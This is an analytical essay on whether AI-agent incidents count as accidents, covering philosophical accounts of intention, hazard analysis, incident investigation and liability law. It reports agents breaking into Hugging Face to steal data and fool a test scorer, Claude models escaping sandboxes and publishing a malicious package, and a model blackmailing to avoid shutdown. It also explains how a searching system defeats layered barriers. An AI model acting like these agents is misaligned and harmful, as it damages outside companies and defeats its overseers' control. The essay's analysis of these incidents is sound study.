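The agents' written reasoning contains both parts of Davidson's pair: a wish to pass or to help others pass, and a belief that Hugging Face might hold something useful. The order of events suggests that the wish and belief caused the attack. Agents read on the board about a breakthrough, wrote that it mattered more than what they were doing, and switched. To confirm the cause, someone would have to delete those sentences and rerun the agents.

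Anscombe's question "Why?" also has an answer in most cases. Her self-knowledge condition is harder to judge, because some runs restarted from an earlier point and lost their recent memory. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but could not remember sending, so it had to work out what it had been doing as an outsider would.

Bratman's conditions fit the larger project well. The agents kept the aim of fooling the scorer for days while changing their means, as goal-directed agents do. They took on parts of the work, asked for permission and mostly respected each other's vetoes. One agent that wanted to replace an absent teammate's file looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and acted only when nobody objected. The attack on Hugging Face was a shorter commitment, and many agents joined it without much thought. Those that spent a day on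 it had a plan, but those that helped briefly may have acted for a reason without having a plan.

It is less clear whose plan it was. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer one that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the newer agent took over as organiser. The project therefore didn't depend on any single run, and it belonged to the group somewhat as a company's plan belongs to the company. The any-agent reading still applies to individual agents. An agent that knew about the break-in and joined it intended its part, whoever thought of it, but one that only unpacked a file for another agent may have intended only that.

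On the belief-desire account, the agents intended to break in and take the data. They did not intend the clean-up work, but if they foresaw it, Harman and Bratman would say the agents caused it intentionally.

### The agent that refused

One agent read on the board about the attack and did not take part. In Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase, it reasoned that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, that this was malicious activity, and that it should avoid taking part.

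The agent was running on one of the same two models as the attackers, so their training did not make joining inevitable. The information on the board was also enough for an agent to recognise the attack. The agent's behaviour provides the comparison with a well-behaved agent that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test requires. By that comparison, the attackers chose a means that harmed another company over one that harmed nobody.

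A single refusal can't support much more than that, because one agent among hundreds might have refused by chance. Rerunning that agent from just before the decision would show whether it usually refuses. The refusal also doesn't prove that the other agents had the same thought and ignored it. The doubts they wrote down are better evidence of that. The break-in would have been just as intentional if every agent had joined.

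Other agents refused particular methods. One considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board first. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get past security, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected appears to be the one that had found the first way into Hugging Face. Its scruples ruled out some options, which is part of what Bratman expects of a planner, but it is odd that they ruled out an email and apparently not the break-in. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

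### The sceptics' verdict

Sceptics deny that the agents intended even the break-in. For Searle, any aim they had derived from people's aims, although, as with the warehouse robot, it is hard to say whose, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the scorer fooled. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the 70,000 messages and files on the board have no meaning of their own. They would have to explain the coordination as one program's output triggering another's. That may be true, but it makes it hard to explain why a veto stopped an email.

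The role-play reading has some support here. The test casts the agents as hackers, and much of their reasoning reads like a thriller. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the board. But the test gave each agent one target, and the agents knew that Hugging Face was outside the test. Although the evidence is confounded, it suggests they were interested in what might help with the scorer rather than what would make a better story. Even if they were only playing hackers, they intruded on real servers.

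### Which definitions exclude it

The table shows what the agents intended according to each account.

| Account | Breaking in | Taking private data | Clean-up work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Intended | Intended | Not intended |
| Causal test | Probably intended | Probably intended | Not directly; obliquely if almost certain |
| Belief-desire account | Intended | Intended | Not intended, but perhaps caused intentionally |
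| Planning account | Intended by agents that stayed with it | Intended by agents that stayed with it | Not intended |
| Sceptics | Not intended | Not intended | Not intended |

On the any-agent reading, a sceptic would class the whole episode as an accident. On the other accounts, the classification depends on the definition's wording. The IAEA applies "unintended" to the event, so the break-in is not an accident. OpenAI's early statement, reported by Fortune, that the models had no malicious intent would not change this, because the IAEA counts unauthorised acts as intentional even without malice. The American military's standard applies "unintentional" to the damage. It would exclude the loss of private data but could still cover the clean-up work, unless the agents foresaw that work and foreseen side effects do not count as unintentional. The European railway directive refers to an "unwanted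 or unintended" event, and since neither company wanted the intrusion, it would be an accident even if all 700 agents had intended every part of it.

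## What the answer changes in safety practice

Whether the Hugging Face intrusion counts as an accident can depend on wording, but the people who have to prevent the next one rarely need to settle the question. They need to decide which dangers to plan for and how far to trust their safeguards. After an incident, somebody has to investigate it, choose a remedy and tell the public. Some of these decisions depend only on whether the system is goal-directed and so adapts to obstacles. Others depend on what the system wanted and believed, and a few depend only on what people call the incident.

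| Decision | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Which dangers to plan for | Whether the system adapts to obstacles |
| How likely several barriers are to fail together | Whether the system adapts to obstacles |
| How often the system will do harm in conditions nobody has tested | What it aims at and believes |
| Who leads an investigation | The word, where the rules use it |
| What an investigation looks for | What the system aimed at and believed |
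| Remedies that close off a route | Whether the system adapts to obstacles |
| Remedies that change the system or its instructions | What it aimed at and believed, and how training produced that |
| Whether anyone has to report the event | The word, if the reporting rule uses it |

The aims and beliefs in the table need only be the kind that the intentional stance ascribes, so a sceptic can treat them as a convenient way to describe patterns in the system's behaviour. No row requires the system to be conscious or to have original intentionality.

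### Working back from the loss

Hazard analysis means working out how a system could cause a loss before one happens. In most older methods, the analyst looks for components that might fail. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out in a handbook, she starts by listing the possible losses and the system states that could lead to them, then maps out what controls what. Next she looks for unsafe control actions, such as a command that comes when it shouldn't, comes too late, or doesn't come at all, and only then works out how each one could happen.

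A deliberate cause comes in at that last step, as one of several possible answers. In *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, Leveson applies the method to Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The loss is damage to the centrifuges, and the hazard is that they spin too fast. The unsafe control action is a command to speed up when they are already at maximum speed. This could happen because a fault or sabotage has given the controller the wrong speed. Leveson suggests a mechanical limiter or an analogue speed gauge, either of which would help in both cases. The real worm showed the operators normal readings while the machines broke, but it could not have falsified the readings on a gauge that bypassed the software.

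Leveson concludes that intent "usually doesn't matter in prevention". In the warehouse robot example, the loss is a burnt building, the hazard is a fire while the smoke alarm is dead, and the unsafe control action is cutting the alarm's power while the bay is in use. An electrician could do that by working on the wrong circuit, an arsonist could do it on purpose, and a robot could do it because it keeps having to stop. If the firm rewired the bay so that the machinery halted whenever the alarm lost power, staff would notice a dead alarm whoever had caused it, and the robot would have no reason to cut the power.

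The analyst needs to know that the robot adapts, but she has not had to decide whether it intends anything. Unlike the electrician, who will not try to defeat the new wiring, the robot may look for a way to keep the machinery running with the alarm off. So each time she adds a safeguard, she has to go through the scenarios again and consider how the robot might get round it.

Leveson also cites definitions from Colonel Bill Young that fit AI agents badly. Safety is about preventing losses from "unintentional actions by benevolent actors", and security is about "intentional actions by malevolent actors". On most accounts of intention, the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted on purpose but had no wish to hurt anyone, so they fit neither definition. An organisation that divides its staff this way could find that neither its safety team, which plans for faults, nor its security team, which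 plans for enemies, has planned for such agents. Young recommends a single analysis covering both safety and security, and Leveson agrees.

The evidence that STPA works comes largely from Leveson's own reports. In one comparison, expert teams analysed the design of a nuclear plant's safety system using the older methods, while two students spent two weeks on it using STPA. Only the students found the scenario behind a serious event that had already happened at a plant with that design. This is encouraging, but analysts could imagine that event if they looked in the right place. A capable AI system may find a route to harm that nobody on the team would have thought of.

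### Two barriers and a system that searches

Engineers often rely on several barriers in a row. Suppose that each of two barriers fails at random on 1 demand in 100. The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has. If the failures are independent, the second chance is still 1 in 100, so the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000.

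If two barriers each fail independently one time in 100, a system that searches for a way through can get past the first and then work on the second from there. On average it needs 100 tries at each, or 200 in all, while a random hazard has to arise 10,000 times to meet both failures at once. If the system makes up to 100 tries at each barrier, its chance of passing the first is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and its chance of passing both is about 40 per cent. A random hazard that arose 200 times would have about a 2 per cent chance of passing both.

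Searching can also defeat both barriers at once. If they share a power cable, the engineer may have left a random fault in the cable out of her calculation because it is so rare. But a system that finds the cable and learns what it does can cut it. Agents that share their discoveries, as the ones on the message board did, have a further advantage, because only one of them needs to find the way past each barrier.

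The product of 1 in 10,000 still holds in one case, where the 1 in 100 figure means that one barrier in every hundred has a hole and the rest have none. Repeated attempts cannot get through a barrier with no hole, so if the two barriers have independent designs, only one pair in 10,000 can be passed at all. Even then, the engineer has to count every hole, including those that ordinary use would almost never expose.

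This arithmetic does not depend on intention. It applies to a rat testing a fence and to a program that tries options blindly and keeps what works. Even someone certain that robots intend nothing should therefore reject the figure of 1 in 10,000.

Leveson and Thomas object more broadly that such calculations assume failures are random, while software and people don't fail at random. In one of their examples, an airliner's battery maker had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The system for clearing the smoke also failed, because the malfunction had shut down the unit that powered it. So barriers can fail together even when no agent is trying to defeat them. An engineer who finds a shared power unit can fix the problem by separating the two systems, but an AI system searching for a way past the barriers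 will go on to look for another.

In September 2026, Anthropic described a search of this kind in an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. One model, Claude Mythos 5, set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It then uploaded the package, and fifteen systems installed it.

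An engineer also needs to know how often a system will start searching. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent. Those rates are hard to apply to a real network, because in every run where a model did severe harm, it had correctly described the situation as at least partly fake. The rate on a real network depends on whether the model would recognise the network as real and whether that would stop it. Predicting the rate in untested conditions therefore requires some view of what the model believes and wants.

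### A deliberate act inside the system

Aviation investigators have already dealt with a case in which part of the system caused harm on purpose. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. All 150 people on board died.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. It defines an accident as an event in the operation of an aircraft in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is seriously damaged or goes missing. The definition doesn't use the word "unintended", but it excludes injuries that people inflict on themselves or others. On a literal reading, the deaths alone might not have made the crash an accident, but the destruction of the aircraft did, because the exclusion doesn't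 cover damage.

Annex 13 makes prevention the sole purpose of a safety investigation and keeps proceedings about blame separate. If investigators learn or suspect that the event involved "unlawful interference", such as a hijacking or sabotage, the person in charge must immediately alert the aviation security authorities. The rule does not require the investigators to stop, and the European Union's regulation on air accident investigation explicitly allows them to continue after sharing evidence with those authorities.

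In France, the two inquiries ran at the same time. The BEA, the French accident investigator, began work on the day of the crash. Two days later, the Marseille prosecutor announced that, judging by the cockpit voice recording, the co-pilot appeared to have acted deliberately. The BEA continued for another year and found that he had briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times on the outbound flight that morning. In its final report in March 2016, it attributed the crash to his deliberate and planned action.

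The BEA also asked why a man with a serious mental disorder was still flying. He had not told the aviation doctors about his illness, and the BEA thought this was probably because he feared losing his career. He also lacked insurance that would have replaced his income. Other doctors knew how ill he was, but German rules did not make clear when the danger to the public outweighed a patient's confidentiality. The BEA's recommendations addressed these problems and included support programmes in which pilots can confide in colleagues. European rules later required airlines to offer such programmes and to assess pilots psychologically before employing them on passenger flights.

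Airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after the hijackings of September 2001, and the co-pilot used the lock, which was meant to stop attackers, to keep the captain out. Within days of the crash, the European regulator recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times, though in 2016 it left the matter to each airline's assessment. The BEA did not recommend changing the doors.

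Finding that the act was deliberate brought in the prosecutor but didn't end the safety work. Nearly all the remedies came from asking why the co-pilot did it, and in particular why he had hidden his illness. Intent has a greater effect on investigations in the United States. If the Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, determines that an intentional criminal act may have caused a crash, the Board must hand the lead to the FBI, although it can keep investigating. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, a dispute about whether an AI system intended harm could determine who got the logs first.

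AI investigators have no legal standing comparable to the BEA's. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms of the Hugging Face investigation and limited it to the week of the attack. An AI incident can therefore go without a proper investigation whether or not it is classified as an accident.

### Asking about motives

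In late July 2026, METR asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the central questions would be which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. METR put the word in quotation marks, and its questions don't depend on a theory of what motives are. Investigators would ask whether the agent took steps to deceive people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fix would deal with the cause.

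Investigators need a lot of access to answer these questions. METR wants them to run the models in similar situations, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. Retraining a model without some of the data would show whether that data had caused the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had far less access at OpenAI.

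*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes a similar list of what companies should keep available to investigators, including activity logs, access to the system and information about its tools. It sorts causes into those in the system, such as its training data; those in its context, such as malicious text planted in its input; and cognitive ones, such as misunderstanding a request. An investigator can use the last category without deciding whether the agent has a mind, much as she can say that a navigation system had the wrong position.

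How a developer classifies an incident can depend on what it thinks the AI believed. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the first three of its four incidents and called them closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that the internet it could reach was a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement after a more thorough analysis found that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards the simulation theory despite considerable evidence against it. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

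Much of the new evidence came from editing what the models had seen and rerunning them from points within the transcripts. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, although it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when the edits added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. It had originally identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise.

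Those results point to different remedies. The test instructions never said which systems were in scope. Saying so would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but would be less likely to help with a model that explains away signs of danger. For Mythos 5, the promising remedy was training. Anthropic had trained two versions, one with some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the other version, partly because staff found it more usable, and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, more training of this kind lowered the median score for biased reasoning in simulated tests to 2 out of 10, compared with 4 for the released model.

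Anthropic investigated itself and found no single root cause. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, but they didn't need to settle that question to find that one model responded to clues about permission and another largely ignored clues about harm. METR has agreed to investigate the same incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

### Remedies and role-play

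Some remedies work whether or not the AI intended harm. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and a firm can cut off that access without deciding what Claude believed.

Many protections for victims also don't depend on whether the model intends harm. When the model in the blackmail scenario threatened to expose Kyle's affair, it may have wanted to avoid shutdown, or it may have been playing a character in a thriller. Either way, Kyle gets the same email, his marriage suffers the same damage if the model sends the evidence to his wife, and the company has equally good reason to take away the model's access to email. If the threat is only role-play, the model might never carry it out, but neither Kyle nor his employer can tell that from the email.

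Whether the blackmail was role-play matters when the company retrains the model. Kutasov and colleagues' stories about well-behaved AIs make sense as a remedy for a model that is copying fiction. If the blackmail had come from a stable aim of staying in operation, better stories might have changed how the model talked about shutdown without changing the aim. The company could find out by testing the retrained model in situations that threaten its operation but don't resemble fiction.

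Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, goes further and suggests dropping the distinction between misuse, where people use AI to do harm, and misalignment, where the AI decides to do it. He proposes thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions" of humans and AIs that try to take power illegitimately, and says that most of the time nobody needs to know who is in charge of one. His technical examples are good. For instance, detecting a model that will suddenly change its behaviour is much the same problem whether the model developed that tendency in training or an attacker planted it.

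Ngo offered this as a provocation in a short talk, and it holds up better for preventing incidents than for responding to them. If a customer told an agent to attack a company, closing the customer's account removes one cause. If nobody told it to, closing the account may not be enough, because another customer's agent may do the same. An investigator has to find out where the aim came from before choosing a remedy.

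### Reports and the words in them

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which incidents to make public. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that he could not be sure the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, because reporting is voluntary. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

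If legislators make reporting compulsory, companies could exploit a law that refers to intent. A company required to report "unintended" events could argue that its agent meant to do what it did, and one required to report "deliberate" misconduct by an AI could argue that machines do nothing deliberately. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which, as The Decoder puts it, agents "deliberately acted against their users' intentions". Someone who denies that AI systems can act deliberately would have to reduce that count to zero, although the sandbox escapes and faked results still happened. Legislators could avoid this problem by basing the rule on events that an outsider can check, such as an AI system disabling a safeguard, getting into a system that its instructions did not cover, or falsifying a record.

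Word choice may also affect whom people blame. Krueger objected to "accident" because it suggests something nobody could have foreseen. Talk of a machine's motives carries a different risk, since a story about rogue agents plotting an attack can draw attention away from the company. OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by The Indian Express, called the episode the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". That description is true, but it mentions only the agents' actions and leaves out the staff who, according to Axios, had seen warning signs and let the tests run.

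The political reaction did not follow this pattern. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September about the agents' "autonomous collusion", but gave more weight to the evidence that OpenAI had known of their "rogue behavior" and let the tests continue, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that he called this reckless. At the hearing, titled "Rogue AI", he compared the agents to a faulty product whose maker should pay for the harm, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026). This is only one senator, but he attributed motives to the agents and still blamed the company.

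In Anthropic's case, asking about the models' motives moved attention towards the developer. An outside partner had built the misconfigured tests, so calling the problem an "operational failure" put much of the fault on the partner's setup. Once Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned badly and acted recklessly, it had to examine its own training and its decision to leave some of that training out.

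What an inquiry examines probably affects who is held responsible more than the words it uses do. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration but, as MeriTalk points out, did not establish when OpenAI learned what the agents were doing. Hawley had to ask the company himself. An investigation that METR would call complete covers the company's training and safeguards as well as the agent's reasoning, and investigators can ask for information about both without deciding whether to call the event an accident.

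## What the answer changes in law

A safety investigator can study an incident without deciding whether a machine intended it, but a criminal court usually cannot convict anyone without finding a particular state of mind. This is because most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty mind (*mens rea*), such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. For example, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

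An AI system is not a legal person, so a prosecutor cannot charge it. A prosecutor could charge the company, but nobody at OpenAI told its agents to enter Hugging Face. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a survey of the legal commentary, the software developer Voss (2026) points out that even the versions of the offence that cover reckless or accidental damage require the access itself to be intentional. The Act therefore requires an intentional break-in, much as the IAEA's definition of an accident depends on whether the event was intended.

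On most accounts of intention, the agents had the state of mind the Act requires, since they broke in on purpose and knew it was against the rules. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the attack, they would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* warns that likening what AI systems do to what people do can hide important differences between them. One difference counts against OpenAI, because it could have switched off every agent at once, which no employer can do with its staff.

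### Employees and agents

The comparison with an employee matters in civil law too. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent's break-in very differently, "at least for now" (quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). Employers have to pay for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Voss reports Weil's example of a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who works the door too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. Weil thinks this rule doesn't cover models because they are neither people nor employees.

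If legislators extended the rule to AI agents, courts would have to ask about the agents' motives, since the two bouncers might throw the same punch and differ only in why they threw it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test OpenAI had set, but they used means it had forbidden, so they are more like the rough bouncer. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the scorer, which defeated the purpose of the test. A court could settle this using the kind of aims that the intentional stance ascribes.

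### Testing the machine's own state of mind

*AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (Lagioia and Sartor, 2020) considers whether an AI system can carry out a criminal act, have the guilty mind that goes with it, and have the mental capacities needed for responsibility. The paper uses a belief-desire-intention model. If a program were built on that model, a court could in principle identify in it an intention to enter a server and a belief that it lacked permission. Ashton's definitions of intent would let a court do something similar using the program's forecasts and options. With an agent built on a language model, the court would have to rely on the agent's notes and on reruns.

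Even a clear finding that an AI system intended harm would not be enough to convict it, because criminal liability also requires certain capacities. A three-year-old who pushes her brother off a chair means to do it, but no court would convict her.

Lagioia and Sartor also discuss the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot that a Swiss art collective gave $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random items from illegal online markets. In 2015 it bought ten ecstasy pills. Voss recounts that police held the bot for three months, then returned everything except the drugs and charged nobody. The bot chose at random, so it intended at most to buy something. The artists knew where it was shopping, so the more natural question is whether they were reckless.

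Few people support punishing machines. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI systems and criminal liability*, found that no major European Union initiative, and few national legal systems, had taken up criminal liability for AI. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI Crime'*, suggest using deterrence instead of blame. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts to prevent it. Although the agent can't deserve punishment, penalties can still change its behaviour if it takes them into account when choosing what to do.

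This proposal avoids the philosophical dispute because it requires only that a system respond to penalties. Its weakness is that a penalty can encourage deception. The July agents expected to be penalized for cheating, which led them to look for a way to fool the scorer.

### What the people behind it knew

A court can instead look to the people who made or ran the system, as Singapore's Court of Appeal did in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). In April 2017, after a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades. It argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had known that the buyers were trading by mistake, but software had made the trades on both sides. The majority therefore asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed between writing the program and the trades. He had set the extreme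 price as a fallback for missing market data, not to exploit a mistake he expected others to make, so B2C2 won on this point. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach suits a program that always does the same thing in the same circumstances, because the programmer has in effect made its decisions in advance. It fits the OpenAI case less well, because nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule about Hugging Face. The trial judge in Singapore expected that the law would have to develop further for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own.

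For a trained agent, the question becomes how much risk the company knew it was taking. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the news agency AFP (via The Straits Times) that a criminal case would require a company to be at least reckless, and he doubted that one would succeed. He described recklessness as going ahead despite being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur. That standard is stricter than the usual one for recklessness and closer to oblique intent.

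Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could claim not to have known that they might. After several incidents, he thinks, another one is at least "knowing". He moves too quickly from knowing that something can happen to knowing that it will, but the difference shrinks when a company runs many agents. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into an outside system. The chance that none of them does is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. The company can then be almost certain of a break-in, though it can't say which agent will do it or who the victim will be. It is doubtful that this is enough for a conviction, since courts don't normally say that a construction firm intends the deaths it can expect over many years of large projects.

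FBI director Kash Patel described a much narrower target to Congress in September 2026, saying the bureau should pursue people who created models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*). That standard requires direct intent by humans and would leave out companies that test dangerous systems carelessly. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told the same reporter that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought an agent's intention would be hard to attribute to the company. At that point the FBI had not announced any investigation.

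### Judging conduct instead

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do. They worry that laws which depend on intention could therefore immunise the use of AI from liability. They propose holding the people and companies behind the systems to objective standards, which compare what someone did with what they should have done. In copyright, for example, a court would ask whether the company had made enough effort to reduce the risk of copying, rather than whether each output copied somebody's work.

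The most familiar objective standard is negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that without examining the car's data. The Hugging Face case is less simple, but Voss found evidence that would help a plaintiff. The ExploitGym paper, published in May 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, reports that GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in tests, but 90 of them didn't count because it had used a flaw other than the one assigned. When the researchers turned OpenAI's normal safety filters back on, the filters stopped 88.2 per cent of runs before the agent had used any tools, and the other runs got no further than exploring. OpenAI ran the July test with reduced safeguards.

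The defence is that a test of dangerous abilities has to let the model use them, and that removing safeguards for a test is no more a crime than removing a car's brakes for a crash test. That justifies switching off the filters but not weak containment, and a plaintiff would say that turning off one safeguard made the others more important.

Strict liability goes further than negligence, because the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. American courts already apply it to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals, and Weil would extend it to frontier AI development. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill that would apply it only to developers of the most powerful models, and only for catastrophes such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face intrusion would almost certainly fall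 below that threshold. Neither negligence nor strict liability requires a court to decide whether a machine intended anything.

### California's bar on blaming the machine

A machine's intention could still matter as a defence. If someone carelessly leaves a gun out and another person deliberately fires it, the careless person may argue that the other's act caused the injury, not their own carelessness. An AI company could try the same argument about its agent, and it would sound more persuasive the more the agent seemed to act for its own reasons.

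California ruled out that argument in Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect on 1 January 2026. In a lawsuit against someone who developed, modified or used an AI system, the defendant may not claim "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or entities. A company could still argue that nobody could have predicted the harm, though Calo thinks that will be harder now that such attacks have begun to happen. The rule applies only to civil cases, and plaintiffs must still prove their case.

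That limit matters in the lawsuit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, brought against OpenAI on 29 September. Hugging Face had chosen not to sue. The nonprofit says it was not a victim but argues that California's unfair competition law gives it the right to sue, according to Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Its complaint alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused others to, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports, and uses section 1714.46 to counter the possible defense that the agents did the hacking. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

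The difficult word is "knowingly". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the nonprofit as arguing from what the staff knew. But the staff seem to have known that agents were getting loose, not that any were heading for Hugging Face. If a court requires knowledge of this particular break-in, only the agents had it at the time, and the nonprofit would have to persuade the court that agents can know things and that their knowledge counts as the company's.

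California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided most of this difficulty when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and it attributes knowledge to the company, which it says "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight" (Lecher (2026), *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). People at OpenAI certainly knew they were running the test, so the argument will be about how dangerous it was and how good the oversight was. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made 27 incidents public. It wants an injunction and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI replied that the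 suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found (NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)).

Florida's attorney general has also asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. He calls the company's product reckless and, like Bonta, does not need to prove what the agents intended.

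### What jurors might think

Jurors may form a view about the machine whether or not a legal rule requires one. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people a story in which a human, a group or an AI-driven robot knowingly risked serious harm, which either happened or didn't. Participants attributed recklessness and a desire to do harm to all three to a similar degree, and their judgements of blame were also fairly similar. When allowed to say that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, they were unwilling to do so. They blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people sense the danger of letting the responsible humans off.

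*Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), another experiment by the same researchers, gives a reason to worry about that danger. Its 347 participants considered an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system, the more blame they seemed to shift to it from its human user. Section 1714.46 forbids a company to argue that its AI acted autonomously, but a juror could still believe that it did.

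People may also want to punish machines without believing that they have minds. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed more than 3,000 people and found that participants wanted to punish automated agents, although they did not attribute mental states to the agents or expect the punishment to deter anyone. The two groups of researchers may disagree about mental states because they used different scenarios and questions. All of this evidence comes from short written stories, whereas jurors at a trial would hear weeks of testimony about how the system worked.

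### Where a court needs the philosophy

A court needs a theory of machine intention only if a rule depends on the machine's own state of mind, as it would if legislators made AI systems criminally liable or a judge treated an agent's knowledge as its company's. Rules about negligence, strict liability or what a company's staff knew don't require such a theory, and neither do many of the duties that follow an attack. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that a company hacked by an AI agent has the same duty to notify people of a data breach as any other hacked company.

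Even where an AI system's state of mind matters, a court may not need to decide what a mind is. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been just a description of someone's mental state. Courts infer it from conduct, and they attribute it to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would treat AI systems as agents without making them legal persons, and would attribute their actions to the humans responsible. Voss likes the idea but objects that no law yet provides for it.

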